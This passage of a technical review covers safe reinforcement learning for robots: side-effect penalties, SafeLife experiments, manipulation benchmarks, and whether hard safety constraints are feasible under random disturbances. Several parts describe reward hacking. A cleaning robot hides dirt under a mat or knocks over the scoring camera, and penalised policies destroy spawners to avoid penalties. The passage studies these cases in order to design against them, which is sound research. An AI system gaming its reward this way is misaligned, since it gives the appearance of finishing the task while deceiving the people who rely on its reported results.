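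The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because the robot then receives no penalty for inaction and is never penalised twice for the same action.

Doing nothing can be harmful, however, as when a driver on a winding road does nothing and crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car with a stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee, since doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that such a default is hard to define for every task at once.

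### A penalty inside a safe set

A designer who wants both protections can combine them in one problem:

maximise E[Σ γ^t (r_proxy(t) − β d(t))]
subject to P(x(t) is outside the safe set for some t from 0 to N) ≤ δ

Here r_proxy(t) is the proxy reward at step t, and d(t) is the side-effect measure after that step. For the carriage, the proxy reward encourages it to wipe the table, the penalty discourages it from breaking the vase, and the constraint limits how often it runs off the rail.

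None of these parts addresses the problem of the robot covering dirt with the mat. Relative reachability without discounting does not penalise this, because the carriage can drag the mat back. It does penalise wiping. If nobody can put the dirt back, wiping eight spots makes every state in which any of them is dirty unreachable, and d_RR rises to 0.996. The penalty therefore makes covering the dirt more attractive relative to cleaning it. A more direct remedy is to compute the reward from a re-rendered camera image, so that moving objects the task did not name earns no credit.

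The two protections can also conflict. The carriage with momentum, for example, needs 30 centimetres to stop from a speed of 30 centimetres a second. Suppose a vase stands near the end of the rail, and braking less than 30 centimetres from the end shakes the table enough to topple it. If the designers forbid any action that could break the vase, the carriage must finish braking before it enters that stretch, so at this speed it must begin at least 60 centimetres from the end. This shrinks the controlled-invariant set. If a disturbance pushes the carriage into the stretch while it is still moving outwards, no command satisfies both rules.

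A penalty leaves the braking manoeuvre available, but the stepwise baseline can cause braking to be penalised. Suppose the carriage will run off the rail within a second unless it brakes, and an auxiliary reward gives one point for each step on the rail. Compared with doing nothing, braking changes Q from 1 to 10. Attainable utility preservation penalises that change exactly as it penalised breaking the vase, while running off the rail incurs no penalty. Designers can avoid this by making the safety filter's backup policy, here braking, the default action.

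When the two conflict, limiting side effects should usually come second to keeping the robot in the safe set. A carriage that leaves the rail to spare a vase may hit the vase anyway, as well as other things on the table. The combined problem enforces this priority by not allowing an exit probability above δ, however much that would reduce side effects. The robot may still use up the permitted risk, for example by braking later than it should to keep the table steady. If something in the robot's path matters more than staying on the rail, such as a person's hand, a general penalty on changes is the wrong way to protect it. Designers who know about such a danger can exclude the dangerous states from the safe set directly.

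A second ordering is between the robot's task and its treatment of others. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts its method with an earlier one that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only as far as a fixed loss of performance allows. The 2026 method puts acceptable treatment of others first and uses the robot's own objective to choose among the remaining options. If every careful route took too long, the earlier method would let the carriage break a vase, while the 2026 method would have it leave the table dirty.

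Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, use a cap on side effects instead of a price. They maximise the reward subject to

P(a run has side effects of category i) ≤ d_i

with a separate limit for each category, such as mild or severe. This has the same form as the bound on exit probability, so a designer could impose both. They first train a policy without regard to side effects, have people label its runs by category, and train a neural network on the labels. A second round of training then raises the penalty on a category for as long as its estimated share of runs exceeds the limit. Nobody has to decide how many points a vase is worth, and the harm can depend on a whole sequence of actions. But the network can only recognise the kinds of harm that people labelled, and its errors pass into the estimated probabilities.

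The right penalty weight, β, is also hard to find. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on a hidden performance measure, which a real designer doesn't have. In 2020 they used the highest β that still let the robot finish its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the weight while the system runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

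### Changes that the robot did not cause

Leaving the safe set counts as an exit whether a bad command or a slipping belt caused it. But a side effect is supposed to be the robot's doing, so a penalty for side effects has to separate changes the robot caused from changes with other causes, which is difficult when the dynamics are random.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase in 10 per cent of runs. Suppose the robot's program obtains a baseline by simulating the run without the robot, and the simulation draws its own random events. A robot that does nothing then finds a broken vase in 10 per cent of runs, and in 90 per cent of those the simulated vase is still standing, so the robot is penalised in 9 per cent of runs for a vase it never touched. If it guards the vase from the person, it is never penalised, at least under a measure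 that penalises only losses. The robot therefore has an incentive to interfere, which the inaction baseline was meant to remove. Their proof that the future-task reward never favours interference covers only worlds without randomness.

They would prefer to compare each run with its counterfactual, the same run with the same person and the same luck but without the robot's actions. This is simple in a simulator, because the program can reuse its random numbers, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to do it anywhere else. A camera over a real table records what the person did while the carriage was moving, but not what the person would have done otherwise.

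### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a larger test for side effects. Its levels are grids of 26 by 26 cells based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell comes alive, survives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A simulated robot earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red ones, and then heads for an exit. Fragile green patterns lie in between, and damaging them does not affect the reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random and keep the board changing whatever the robot does.

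The policies were trained with a simple starting-state penalty, which subtracts λ points for every cell that differs from its original condition and returns them if the robot restores the cell. The table gives averages over 100 levels, each played ten times, with score and damage each shown as a share of the maximum possible. Runs end after about 1,000 steps.

| Task | λ | Score | Steps | Green damage | Yellow damage |
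|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | – |
| Building, no spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | – |
| Removing, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| Removing, no spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| Building, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Building, spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Removing, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
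| Removing, spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Removing, spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In levels without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage by 30 to 40 per cent and lowered the score modestly. It did much worse in levels with spawners. On the removal task, even the smaller penalty raised the damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09, about the value for an untouched board, to 0.91. Each new yellow cell is a departure from the starting state, so the policy avoided penalties by destroying yellow cells and their spawners, which is interference, as in the sushi restaurant.

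In a third task, the robot's only goal is to reach the exit. It can get there through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that regrow after a disturbance. The policy reached the exit in 64 per cent of runs without a penalty, 6.7 per cent with λ at 0.1, and 3.4 per cent with λ at 0.2. Damage to the green patterns did not fall (0.62 without a penalty, then 0.65 and 0.75). Wainwright and Eckersley explain that in levels with random elements the robot starts losing points soon after a run begins, for reasons that look arbitrary, and this obscures the reward for the task.

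### Allowing for randomness

Wainwright and Eckersley measured damage by comparing distributions instead of single states. After each run, they let the level continue for 1,000 more steps and recorded how often each kind of cell occupied each place. They did the same for a copy of the level without the robot. The damage score is the smallest total distance that cells would have to move to turn one record into the other, plus a penalty for missing or new cells. A yellow region that keeps changing therefore scores as almost undamaged if its average density is the same as in the copy.

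The comparison is never exact, since even two untouched copies of a level with spawners differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of random cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps, so reducing it to 1 per cent would take 100,000 steps instead of 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley also reserve the measure for testing, because a policy trained on it would learn to pass the test without necessarily learning to avoid side effects in general. The measure also requires an untouched copy of the world, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

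Attainable utility preservation averages over randomness instead. Suppose the person is about to walk past the vase, with a 10 per cent chance of knocking it over, and an auxiliary reward is worth 10 if the vase survives and 0 if it doesn't. The average value is 9 if the robot does nothing, 0 if it breaks the vase and 10 if it guards it. The robot's penalty is therefore 9λ for breaking the vase, λ for guarding it and zero for staying out of the way. The penalty for breaking the vase is 9λ even in runs where the person would have broken it anyway, so the method doesn't make the comparison with a specific counterfactual that Krakovna and colleagues want. But an idle robot is no longer penalised for random events.

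Turner and colleagues tried this in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, taken from a neural network trained to compress pictures of the board into one number. On the building task with spawners, their policy earned 111 per cent of an ordinary policy's reward and caused 39 per cent of the ordinary policy's side effects. This result answers Wainwright and Eckersley's suspicion that avoiding side effects must always reduce performance. A policy trained with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on the same task.

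The results were mixed on the tasks without spawners. Side effects fell to 28 per cent of the ordinary level on an easy building task, to 63 per cent on a harder one and to about 75 per cent on a removal task. The starting-state penalty caused less damage than attainable utility preservation on the last two, though it also earned less reward. In a separate test, four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one. This surprised the researchers, because more of them should give a better picture of what the robot might destroy. When they raised λ well above its usual value, the robot stopped moving. They tested the policies on the training levels, except in a further experiment on the easy building task. Every run there used a new level, and the method still caused fewer side effects than ordinary training.

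In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate policy on SafeLife's side-effect signal alone. They penalised the main policy when its choice of actions differed from the safe policy's. The safe policy also worked on tasks it had not trained on, so it doesn't need retraining for each one. But if the side-effect signal penalises random changes, the safe policy learns to prevent them.

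*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again compares each action with a specific alternative, a reference action that the designer either fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. It uses this comparison to calculate a harm rate, then subtracts β times that rate from the action's outcome. Its examples, which come from medicine and education, include surgery that leaves an early-stage patient worse off than a milder treatment would have.

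### Robots that handle objects

SafeLife and the gridworlds date from 2017 to 2020. More recent work on robot arms has found many side effects but mostly measures them with hand-written rules. *RoboPRO* (2026) points out that the usual success score gives full marks to a robot that finishes its task by disturbing another object or forcing its way past a cabinet door.

In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens in 97 simulated tasks they wrote, each with a safe solution and a more direct unsafe one. In one task, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. Four general-purpose robot policies completed 33.7 per cent of their runs, but only 9.8 per cent without breaking the task's safety rule, so about 71 per cent of the successes were unsafe. The policies did worst where they first had to deal with something else in the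 scene, such as moving the bottle out of danger, and broke the rule in 88 to 96 per cent of those runs.

Safety instructions helped little. With a general request to work safely, 70 per cent of successes were still unsafe. With a specific warning, such as an instruction to move the bottle first, 73 per cent were unsafe and the completion rate fell to 22 per cent. The tests ran only in simulation, and Luo and colleagues had to write a separate safety check for each task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) also specifies safety task by task, in a formal language. One of its rules requires a jar to stay upright, never drop, and remain on its support until it is closed.

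Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, get closer to a general measure. Their simulator gives every object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100 and falls with excessive force, heat, cold or contact with liquid. Mechanical damage at each step, for example, is

Λ max(load − threshold, 0)

where the load combines the contact forces on the object, and Λ and the threshold describe how fragile it is. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives its task reward minus a weight w times the total damage, which is the penalty from the start of this section with physical damage as d.

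One policy trained on human demonstrations wiped a simulated countertop successfully in every run, but it avoided appreciable damage in only 35 per cent of them. The damage penalty helped on all three tasks where the researchers used it for reinforcement learning. The rate of safe completion rose from 13 to 33 per cent for putting a cereal box on a shelf, from 20 to 100 per cent for moving a cup of water, and from almost 0 to over 80 per cent for placing a plate.

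They also tested a physical Franka arm on shelving a cereal box and on pouring water near a laptop. They trained the policy to imitate only the demonstrations that had damaged nothing, without using the penalty. Over 20 trials, the rate of unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or wetting the laptop, was 15 per cent, against 75 per cent for a policy trained on demonstrations by people who had no damage display. The arm completed about as many tasks (75 per cent against 70). This is good evidence that simulated damage can make a physical robot safer, though it comes from two tasks with ten trials each.

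The health scores depend on people entering each object's fragility by hand, a task Balaji and colleagues hope AI models can take over. The scores cover only physical damage to objects that the simulator tracks, whereas relative reachability would also penalise the robot for a box stuck in a corner. They also amount to a starting-state baseline, since any loss of health counts against the robot, whoever caused it. This is harmless while the robot is alone in the simulated kitchen, but if a person there dropped a cup, the robot would be penalised.

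In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) describe a robot that learns a penalty for side effects by asking people about selected situations. The robot chooses the form of each question according to how much the answer would reveal and how likely a person is to give it. They tested this in simulation. The designer doesn't have to list the side effects in advance, but somebody still has to recognise each one when the robot asks about it.

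## When no policy can keep a robot inside the set

A safety filter can only choose among commands the robot can carry out. If no command keeps every possible next state inside the safe set, and the same is true of every smaller set within it, the hard constraint is infeasible. No reward, training method or filter can then make the robot satisfy it.

Whether a policy can keep a robot inside the set depends on how large the disturbances can be compared with the motor's commands and the size of the set. The carriage with disturbances of at most 0.1 metres and commands of up to 0.3 metres moves randomly but can still stay on its rail forever. Günster (2024) therefore goes too far in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on robot learning, by stating that engineers cannot enforce hard constraints in random environments at all.

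### A motor too weak for the disturbance

Suppose the largest disturbance rises to 0.4 metres while the command limit stays at 0.3. The carriage must stay between −1 and 1. The deletion algorithm, which removes every state that has no guaranteed safe command, now behaves differently. Since the disturbance can add 0.4, the carriage has to aim for a point within 0.6 of the middle. The motor can move it by 0.3, so only positions within 0.9 of the middle survive the first pass. In the second pass the carriage has to stay within 0.9, so it must aim within 0.5, and only positions within 0.8 survive. The half-width of the remaining set goes

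1.0 → 0.9 → 0.8 → 0.7 → 0.6 → 0.5 → 0.4 → 0.3 → empty

The eighth pass deletes every remaining state because a disturbance of 0.4 can push the carriage out of a set of half-width 0.3, even if the policy steers the carriage towards the exact middle.

After k passes, the remaining positions are those from which the carriage can be guaranteed to stay on the rail for k steps. From the middle, the guarantee lasts seven steps. In the worst case, every disturbance is 0.4 in the same direction. The first moves the carriage to 0.4. After that, the motor can offset only 0.3 of each disturbance, so the carriage drifts outwards by 0.1 each step, reaches the end of the rail at the seventh step and leaves it at the eighth.

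For the general condition, let U be the largest command, W the largest disturbance and L the half-width of the safe set. If the remaining set has half-width c, the carriage must aim within c − W of the middle, which is possible only if c is at least W. The positions from which the motor can reach such an aim lie within

c − W + U

of the middle. If U is at least W, this is no smaller than c and the pass deletes nothing. If U is smaller than W, each pass removes W − U from the half-width until c falls below W and the set vanishes. A controlled-invariant set therefore exists exactly when

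W ≤ U and W ≤ L

If the motor is too weak, a longer rail extends the time for which the carriage is guaranteed to stay inside the set, but not indefinitely. In this example, a ten-metre rail would raise the guarantee from seven steps to 47. Even a stronger motor cannot guarantee that the carriage stays inside a set that is too narrow, because the disturbance arrives after the command.

Knowing that no policy can guarantee the robot stays inside the set, we can infer little about how soon it will fail. Suppose each disturbance is equally likely to take any value between −0.4 and 0.4, independently of the others, and the carriage always moves back towards the middle as far as it can. It leaves the rail only after a long run of nearly maximal disturbances in one direction, and the chance that it is off the rail at any given step is below one in a billion. That probability depends on the disturbances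 being independent. If the rail tilts, so that the disturbance is 0.4 in the same direction every second, the carriage leaves the rail in eight seconds.

Even with independent pushes, the carriage will leave eventually. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves this for robots that follow a fixed policy and face disturbances that can fall anywhere in a known, bounded range. Such a robot has a positive chance of staying in the safe set forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a smaller set that no disturbance can push the robot out of. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) has a related result for robots that choose their actions. Under a technical condition, a robot can stay in a set forever with some fixed positive probability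 from each of the set's states only if the set contains a controlled-invariant set.

If no policy can keep the robot inside any part of the safe set, then from every state some finite run of bad disturbances will push it out. When the safe set is bounded, there is a fixed number of steps within which the robot has at least a fixed minimum probability of leaving, wherever it starts. It faces at least that risk again in every later period of the same length while it operates.

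### Noise with no largest value

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no motor and no rail can satisfy W ≤ U and W ≤ L. Oh and colleagues' theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce the robot's long-run performance assumes a non-empty controlled-invariant set. No such set exists on a rail with constant Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not apply there.

Suppose that every action in every safe state leaves the robot with a probability of at least e of being outside at the next step. Then, whatever the policy,

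P(the robot survives N steps) ≤ (1 − e)^N

To prove this, let S(N) be the best chance of surviving N steps from any safe state.

1. With no steps left, S(0) = 1.
2. To survive N steps, the robot must still be inside after the first, which has a probability of at most 1 − e for every action.
3. It must then survive N − 1 more steps from wherever it is, which has a probability of at most S(N − 1).
4. So S(N) ≤ (1 − e) S(N − 1), and repeating this N times gives the bound.

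The proof also covers policies that depend on the past or pick actions at random. If e is above zero, the bound falls to zero as N grows.

With a Gaussian disturbance, the carriage's exit probability is lowest when it aims for the middle of the rail, since the bell curve is highest at its centre. With a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, e is about 0.000063. If the motor is strong enough to re-centre the carriage at every step, the chance of survival equals the bound. The table gives the resulting exit probabilities for this and two other noise levels, at one step a second.

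| Standard deviation | 100 steps | One hour | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.006% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 m | 0.6% | 20% | 84% |
| 0.30 m | 8% | 95% | over 99.9% |

These are the lowest exit probabilities any policy can achieve. At 0.25 metres the carriage stays inside the set for about 4.4 hours on average, and further training cannot extend that time. Wiping the ends of the table would shorten it.

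Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, call it trivial that a robot with unbounded noise eventually enters an unsafe region. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, write that if the safe set contains a region that the robot never leaves once inside, the chance of staying safe forever is the chance of reaching that region safely. Otherwise the chance is zero, which they say is the case with additive Gaussian noise.

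That is correct for a bounded safe set like the rail, but it can fail for an open-ended set. Suppose a robot starts one metre from a wall and moves directly away from it at an average of ten centimetres a second, with the same Gaussian noise of 0.25 metres. By a standard bound for random walks, the chance that it ever hits the wall is at most 4 per cent. The risk falls as the robot gets further away, so no single positive e holds for every state. In a room with a second wall, the robot can't keep moving away from the first indefinitely.

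### A push that grows near the boundary

In these examples, the noise acts after the command and the robot can respond only at the next step. A controller that reacted continuously could push harder as the robot approached the boundary. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves a theorem, published by Clark in 2021, that even a modest push would keep the robot inside with certainty.

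Let h be the distance to the boundary, μ the average speed at which h increases and σ the strength of the noise, so that noise alone spreads the robot's position by σ√t in t seconds. The 2021 theorem required only that

μ ≥ −h

everywhere inside the set. The robot may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. Without noise, a robot that obeys this rule never crosses.

The counterexample is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter with no average movement in either direction. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and h = x. The particle's position after t seconds follows a bell curve whose variance grows with t, so it is sometimes negative. According to the theorem, this should never happen, because μ is zero and the condition therefore holds throughout the set. A carriage one metre from an end of the rail, with its motor off and σ at 0.25, has a 32 per cent chance of reaching that end within 16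 seconds.

The faulty proof split time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, and worked through them in order. But once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely many times in any interval that follows, however short. The later dividing moments therefore all coincide, and the proof doesn't cover any time after that instant. By the time So and colleagues found the mistake, at least five other papers had used the guarantee.

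They then worked out how strong the push has to be. Suppose that

μ/σ² = γ h^(−p)

for some positive γ. If p is below 1 and the noise never drops below some minimum strength, the robot reaches the boundary with positive probability. If p is above 1, or if p is exactly 1 and γ is at least 1/2, it never does. At the threshold the push is

μ = σ²/(2h)

A push can thus grow without limit and still be too weak. One proportional to 1/√h is an example.

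This threshold comes from the logarithm of h, whose average rate of change, μ/h − σ²/(2h²), is zero or positive exactly when μ is at least σ²/(2h). To reach the boundary, ln h would have to diverge to minus infinity. A continuous random path without a downward trend can fall a long way, but it cannot diverge to minus infinity. For use in a controller, So and colleagues also give a corrected condition, which requires a push of about σ²/h close to the boundary, twice the minimum.

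With σ at 0.25, the minimum push is a speed of 0.31 metres a second at ten centimetres from the end of the rail, 3.1 at one centimetre and 31 at one millimetre. A carriage with a top speed of 0.3 metres a second falls short at ten centimetres. The required push keeps growing closer to the end, but the carriage can't push any harder, so the carriage can reach the end. Limited force increases the shortfall, because the motor needs time to build up speed. A digital controller also updates its command only at intervals, so it can't respond to the noise between updates.

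The condition is on the ratio of the motor's push to the noise. If the noise weakens as the robot nears the boundary, an ordinary motor may be strong enough to keep it inside the set.

### When the risk of a first exit fades

A chance constraint can also cover unlimited time:

P(x(t) is in the safe set for every t ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

It may seem that this too requires bounded disturbances. In August 2026, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, showed that it does not. Let p(t) be the probability that the robot leaves the set for the first time at step t. A run can have only one first exit, so the total exit probability for a robot that starts inside is

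p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + …

and the constraint holds if this sum is at most δ. With unbounded noise every term may be positive, but the sum can still be small if the terms shrink fast enough.

For the constraint to hold, the risk has to fall for the robots that are still inside the set. It isn't enough for p(t) to approach zero. For the re-centring carriage with constant Gaussian noise, p(t) = e(1 − e)^(t−1), which shrinks towards zero because fewer carriages are still on the rail at each step, but the terms still add up to 1.

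Cordiano and colleagues give a class of systems where it does. A suitable policy brings the robot towards a resting point so that, on average, its squared distance from that point is at most cρ^t times the squared starting distance, with ρ below 1. Suppose every state outside the safe set is at a squared distance of at least a. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of being outside at step t to cρ^t‖x(0)‖²/a. These limits form a geometric series, whose sum is

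c‖x(0)‖² / (a(1 − ρ))

The constraint is feasible if this is no more than δ.

Suppose the carriage's only disturbance is Gaussian wheel slip, with a standard deviation of 25 per cent of the distance commanded, and the motor can always aim for the middle. Each step then reduces the average squared distance from the middle to 0.0625 of its previous value. If the carriage starts at x = 0.5, the chance that it is off the rail at step t is at most 0.25 × 0.0625^t. These bounds add up to 1.7 per cent over all steps from the first onwards, so the carriage stays on the rail forever with a probability of at least 98.3 per cent, even though the slip has no maximum.

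The noise may also shrink over time. If the carriage re-centres at every step under an ordinary Gaussian disturbance whose standard deviation starts at 0.25 metres and falls by 1 per cent a step, its chance of ever leaving the set is about 0.04 per cent.

Neither example contradicts Gao and colleagues' theorem. In one, a carriage in the exact middle needs no command and so does not slip, which makes that single point a controlled-invariant set. In the other, the noise dies away, so the transition probabilities change over time, which the theorem does not allow.

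The exception suits a robot that comes to rest better than one that wipes tables all day. A working robot is usually disturbed by vibration, uneven surfaces and people, and these disturbances neither vanish at a resting point nor fade with time. Cordiano and colleagues' experiment does not test the exception. Their simulated vehicle steers around a rectangular obstacle at constant speed, with a permitted collision probability of 10 per cent, but they cut off its Gaussian disturbances at 0.3 in each direction.

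### Are real disturbances bounded?

Advocates of hard boundaries can reply that a Gaussian disturbance is only a convenient approximation, because real disturbances, such as a slipping belt, are limited in size. Oh and colleagues, who require a failure probability of exactly zero within the stated operating conditions, note that engineers often design real systems for disturbances that are unknown but bounded.

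This argument is good when the bound follows from how the machine works. Suppose a toothed belt can jump by at most one tooth per second and nothing else disturbs the carriage. The disturbance in any second is then at most the length of one tooth, and if the motor can correct a jump that large, e is zero and the survival bound is no obstacle.

However, it is not enough for the disturbances to be bounded, as the carriage with the weak motor shows. The designer also has to know the bound. Wu, Ong and Xue's method needs the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities. They first use the range to compute a set that no disturbance in that range can push the robot out of. Then they use recorded disturbances to find starting states from which the robot will probably reach this set safely within a limited time. If the true range is larger than the assumed one, the robot may not be safe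 even after it reaches the set.

Records alone cannot establish the maximum size of a disturbance. Suppose engineers record 10,000 independent disturbances in just under three hours, and none exceeds 0.4 metres. At 95 per cent confidence, the share of larger disturbances could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about nine larger disturbances would occur in an eight-hour day.

To be safe, designers can assume a higher bound on the disturbance, but they will then need a stronger motor. The table shows this trade-off for the carriage if its disturbance is in fact Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres.

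| Assumed largest disturbance | Command limit needed | Steps with a larger disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 23% |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 1.6% |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.006% |

One metre is the highest bound that the rail allows, since W cannot exceed L. The guarantee is then that the carriage never leaves the rail as long as no disturbance exceeds one metre. The risk is now that this condition fails, which has an 84 per cent chance of happening in an eight-hour day, the same as the exit probability calculated earlier. With a lower bound, the carriage often stays on the rail after a disturbance that exceeds the bound, because it may be near the middle at the time, but the guarantee no longer covers it.

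A robot can watch for some of the conditions its guarantee depends on. For example, a drone can land when the wind rises, because wind speed often changes slowly enough to measure. Other disturbances, such as somebody bumping into a carriage, come without warning.

The reply therefore works where engineers have more than records to justify the bound, and where the motor and the set are large enough for that bound.

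### Infeasible, or just not found?

A filter may find no permitted command because the constraint is infeasible, because the filter's rule is stricter than the constraint, or because the program failed to find a solution that exists.

A barrier-function filter can reject every command even in the middle of the rail, the safest point. If the disturbance is at most 0.6 metres and the command at most 0.7, then W ≤ U and W ≤ L, and the whole rail is controlled-invariant. The filter requires h, the distance to the nearer end, to keep at least half its value at each step. In the middle h is 1, so it must be at least 0.5 after the step. A disturbance of 0.6 can reduce it to 0.4 even if the command is zero, so no command satisfies the rule. If the designer requires only that h never becomes negative, the command may aim the carriage anywhere within 0.4 metres of the middle.

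The optimisation can also fail. Fushimi and colleagues guarantee their bound on the exit probability only if their filter's optimisation problem has a solution at every step. They prove that this problem is convex for certain barrier functions. A program can't get stuck in a merely local optimum of a convex problem, so if it reports that no solution exists, the report is fairly trustworthy. For other barrier functions the problem may not be convex, and the program may fail to find a command even when one exists.

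Searches for a proof have the same weakness. Mathiesen and colleagues tested a standard method that looks for polynomial barrier functions on a model of a moving vehicle. It either guaranteed only that the probability of staying safe was at least 0, or ran out of computing resources. With a neural network as the barrier function, they guaranteed a probability of at least 87 per cent. Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that dividing the state space into ever smaller cells brings the computed probability arbitrarily close to the true one. Barrier functions may not get that close, but using smaller cells takes more computation.

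Cordiano and colleagues' training method can also signal that no policy is feasible. It penalises leaving the set and raises the penalty for as long as the exit probability is above the limit. For a starting state with no feasible policy, the penalty would grow forever, so they capped it at 400, a value they found by trial and error. A penalty that reaches the cap may mean that the problem is infeasible or only that the cap is too low.

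Proving infeasibility takes an argument that covers every policy. For the carriage with the weak motor, the deletion algorithm provides one because its passes are exact. For a more complicated robot, engineers can compute a set that is sure to contain the largest controlled-invariant set. If the computed set is empty, no policy can keep the robot inside. If they instead compute a set that is sure to lie inside the largest one, an empty result does not prove infeasibility. With random motion, no policy can keep the robot inside if every action has an exit probability of at least e, where e is positive.

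### Fallbacks

Redesigning the robot or the set is the only fallback that can restore a hard guarantee for a working robot. For the carriage with the weak motor, raising the command limit from 0.3 to 0.4 makes the whole rail controlled-invariant, and so does reducing the largest disturbance to 0.3. A better belt can't make e zero under Gaussian noise, but reducing the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.20 metres lowers the exit probability over eight hours from 84 to 1.6 per cent. A solid stop at each end of the rail would prevent exits if it were strong enough and the carriage could withstand the impact.

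Stopping helps only if a stopped robot is safe. If the carriage switches off its motor in the middle of the rail while the Gaussian disturbance continues, it has roughly an even chance of leaving the set within 16 seconds. With the motor re-centring it, the chance is 0.1 per cent. A brake that clamps the carriage to the rail is much better because it prevents any movement. Clamping creates a region that the robot never leaves, the first of Laurenti and Lahijanian's two cases. The carriage can then leave the set only while it is working. A job of 100 steps followed by clamping has an exit probability of at least 0.6 per cent, however long the carriage stays clamped.

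If the robot has to keep moving, designers can maximise its chance of staying inside. Let V_k(x) be the best chance of surviving k more steps from x. V_0 is 1 inside the set, every V_k is 0 outside it, and for x inside

V_k(x) = the maximum over u of the average of V_{k−1}(x′)

where x′ is the next state. This problem has an answer even when the hard constraint is infeasible. Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that the best policy need not choose at random or remember earlier states. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, had already shown for a broader class of systems that memory doesn't help.

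The policy ignores the task, though. It re-centres the carriage at every step and never wipes the ends of the table. The criterion also needs a time limit, because over unlimited time every policy for this carriage has a survival chance of zero, so a careful policy scores the same as a reckless one. A limit also matters for computation, because when Gao and colleagues divide continuous states into cells, their bound on the error grows with every step.

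Designers can still use the maximum to work out which chance constraints are feasible. No policy can keep the carriage's exit probability over an hour below 20 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent is as infeasible as a limit of zero. Designers have to accept either more risk or a shorter period. With a limit of 1 per cent, the longest feasible period is 158 steps.

Within such limits, a chance constraint still lets the robot do its task. Gao and colleagues look for a set in which every state has some policy that keeps the robot in the set for N steps with at least a chosen probability. Their algorithm resembles the deletion algorithm. It calculates the best probability for every state, deletes the states where that probability is too low, and repeats, since each deletion lowers the probability for others. Once the robot leaves the set, the best policy in Cordiano and colleagues' formulation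 no longer accounts for safety, only performance. That may be acceptable if the robot is already wrecked, but not if it can still do damage.

A time limit can also mislead if it moves forward with every step. A re-centring carriage can have, at every step, a 99 per cent chance of staying on the rail for the next 158 steps. But an eight-hour day contains 182 such periods, so the chance of leaving the rail during the day is still 84 per cent. Designers should set N to the length of the whole job, or to the time until something such as clamping removes the risk.

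Slack lets the filter break its rule by as little as possible. For the carriage with the weak motor at x = 0.95, the filter must aim within 0.6 of the middle, but the motor can only reach 0.65. With slack, the filter aims for 0.65, and the worst disturbance would then take the carriage five centimetres past the end. The designer adds a large penalty on slack so that the filter uses it only when it has to. With the hard constraint replaced by a penalty, the filter no longer guarantees that the robot stays inside the set, but it always has a command to issue, even after the robot has left. Cordiano and colleagues used slack in the predictive controller that they compared with their own method, so that the controller would still have a solution if the vehicle entered the obstacle region.

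## Whether confinement stops reward hacking

If the designers have specified the safe set correctly and a perfect filter keeps the robot inside it, any remaining reward hacking must happen within the set.

### The best-scoring policy inside the set

Oh and colleagues prove that training behind a perfect filter can find the best safe policy, and their proof holds whether or not the reward is correct. With a proxy reward, the "best" policy is the one that earns the most proxy reward without leaving the safe set. If that policy is a hack, better training brings the robot closer to it.

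On the table with ten spots of dirt, wiping scores 8 on both the proxy and the true reward, while dragging the mat scores 10 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Suppose the carriage can also run off the end of the rail and knock over the camera, which then photographs a bare wall. This also scores 10 on the proxy, but it wrecks the carriage. A perfect filter prevents the crash but still allows dragging the mat, which scores two points more than wiping on the proxy.

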